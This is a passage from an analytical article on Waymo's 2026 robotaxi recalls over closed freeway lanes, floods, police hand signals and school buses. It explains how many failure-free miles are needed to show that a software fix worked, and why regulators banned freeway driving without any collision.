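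The failures returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the filing for recall 26E086 lists eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The eight presumably include the three cars that entered the Route 101 closure on November 5. On November 6, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their cars.

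California's DMV issued its freeway ban on November 11. The order became public on November 17, when Waymo was also suspending freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. Waymo filed the recall on November 19. It was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

By then, Waymo had made two repairs. The April measures dealt with planned closures, but a month later cars drove between cones. The June software dealt with cones and priorities, but the cars mishandled closed lanes again in October. Each repair may have worked for the events that prompted it but been too narrow.

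### Flooded roads and police hand signals

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in, and the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. But in May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The restriction may have been too narrow because it covered only faster roads.

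The hand-signal recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer signalled the Waymo to stop and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The officer's order still applied, but the software evidently acted on what its sensors could detect at that moment. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on November 6, about six months after the crash.

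### What the failures had in common

In most of these events, the car kept driving as if nothing were wrong. According to Waymo's school-bus filing, the sensors for detecting pedestrians were working throughout. That is reassuring about a child in the road, but it also means a check for broken equipment wouldn't have helped. The software had put a sensible aim, keeping out of a bus's way, above a legal duty to wait. At least some of the May freeway entries had a similar cause. The exception is the flooded road, where the software detected the danger but responded too weakly.

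A repair that changes how the car ranks its possible actions needs a test for the opposite mistake. For example, a car that now always waits for a school bus might block an ambulance. A car that slows whenever it might be in a construction zone could brake on an open freeway with a truck behind it.

Cars also failed in groups, with five on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 5. This is likely when cars run identical software, but a fleet can also share warnings. If all seven cars on May 18 entered the same closure, a warning from the first could have kept the other six out. A person or a system would have to notice the first car's entry, which is hard when the car doesn't flag it.

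Outsiders noticed many of the events. School buses recorded them on video, passengers and television stations described them, and the highway patrol dealt with one on the freeway. Freedom Bunker reports that the patrol had no communication with Waymo during that incident. Outside reports are incomplete. For example, if only one school bus in four had a working camera (a made-up figure), 20 recorded passes would suggest about 80 in all. In 2025, NHTSA knew of one incident from the media, but it judged the likelihood of others to be high because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week.

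Almost none of this showed up in the crash record. In December 2025, NPR reported that Waymo claimed a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes. By the following November the company was claiming 95%, although it had filed all five recalls during that same year.

### How far the cars must drive to show that a fix worked

The zero-failure test can check a repair as well as a new car. The limit to beat is then the old failure rate:

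miles without a failure needed = 3 ÷ old failure rate

Suppose the cars made a particular mistake 10 times in 10 million miles, and engineers then updated the software. After 3 million miles without the mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. To be equally confident that it has fallen by at least 90%, the company needs 30 million miles without the mistake.

This treats the old rate as known exactly, but 10 failures might have been an unlucky run. The remedy is to look at both periods together. Suppose there were k failures in M miles before the repair and none in n miles after it. If the repair changed nothing, each failure was equally likely to happen anywhere in the combined distance, and the chance that all of them fell in the first part is:

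(M ÷ (M + n))ᵏ

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives:

miles without a failure needed = M × (20^(1/k) − 1)

For 10 failures in 10 million miles, the answer rises only from 3 million to 3.5 million. For rare failures the difference is enormous.

| Failures before the repair | Miles needed if the old rate is exact | Miles needed allowing for chance | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
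| 10 in 10 million miles | 3 million | 3.5 million | 6 days |
| 3 in 10 million miles | 10 million | 17 million | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million miles | 30 million | 190 million | 11 months |
| 1 in 100 million miles | 300 million | 1.9 billion | 9 years |

The last column uses the distances that allow for chance. A company that acts after a single event, as Waymo did with the flooded road, can almost never prove from mileage that its repair worked. Leaving the fault in place for longer would give a better estimate of the old rate, but it would be absurd to do so for that reason. For such failures, the evidence has to come from reconstructing the event and testing many variations of it.

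The freeway repair shows how much the answer depends on what counts as one failure. Waymo's public freeway service had run for about 27 weeks when the seven cars entered closed lanes on May 18. If each entry counts as one failure, thirteen in 27 weeks is about one every two weeks. Assuming for simplicity that the fleet drove the same distance on freeways every week, six weeks without an entry would then seem to show that the June software had helped. The incidents in the November recall begin on October 1, 14 weeks after the return to freeways on June 25, or nine weeks after July 29, so the repair passed this test before the failures came back.

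But the 13 entries happened on only three dates. If each date counts as one failure, the old rate was one every nine weeks, and the test would take 27 weeks, or about 46 allowing for chance. The repair had not passed the test by October. The longer test was the right one, because seven entries by cars with the same software at the same closure count as much closer to one observation than to seven.

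The company also has to count every failure of the same kind, whatever its cause, because the cause doesn't change the danger to a worker in a closed lane. Waymo said that the autumn incidents arose in unusual circumstances, and their cause may differ from the one it repaired in June. The January failure at the Austin bus should count too, even though the car moved off because of a person's mistaken answer. If a company counts only failures with the cause it has repaired, it can report that every repair worked while its cars keep entering closed lanes and passing school buses.

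Miles driven without encountering a stopped school bus or lane closure don't help test a fix for those situations. For example, 16 million miles driven in July, when most schools are closed, provide very little evidence about how the cars handle stopped school buses. The formula works equally well with the number of stopped buses or lane closures encountered in place of miles.

While California's ban lasts, Waymo can count closures there only on test drives with specialists at the wheel. If a specialist takes over near a closure and a replay shows that the car would have entered it, that counts as a failure.

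### Why regulators acted without a collision

In its defence, Waymo says that nobody was hurt, reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or either set of freeway closures, and points to its low crash rates overall. It described the freeway events as "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo's actions partly support this defence. The company found the first school-bus event itself, restricted its cars within a day of the flood and the May freeway entries, and suspended freeway driving in states where nobody had ordered it to.

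The two freeway recalls list 24 incidents and no collisions, but 24 incidents are too few to show that collisions are rare. Even if all of them were independent, the record would be compatible with a chance of up to about 12% that any one entry ends in a collision. The incidents came in groups, so the true upper limit is higher. A collision in a lane where people are working on foot could easily kill someone.

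The DMV based its order on the danger to workers and on the repetition. According to CBS News, it said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. A failure that recurs after a repair shows that the software has a fault and that the company's way of finding and testing repairs missed something, which makes its next assurance less convincing. The order therefore has no end date and lasts until Waymo demonstrates to the department that its corrective action works. NHTSA applied the same reasoning to school buses when it opened an investigation of the remedy.

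Waymo's overall record doesn't resolve these concerns, because it covers only surface streets. The record is a good reason not to ban the cars altogether, and the DMV still allowed them on surface streets, where Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The freeway ban makes some trips slower and will send some passengers to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Nobody can say how many injuries that will cause, because the cars' freeway record is too short.
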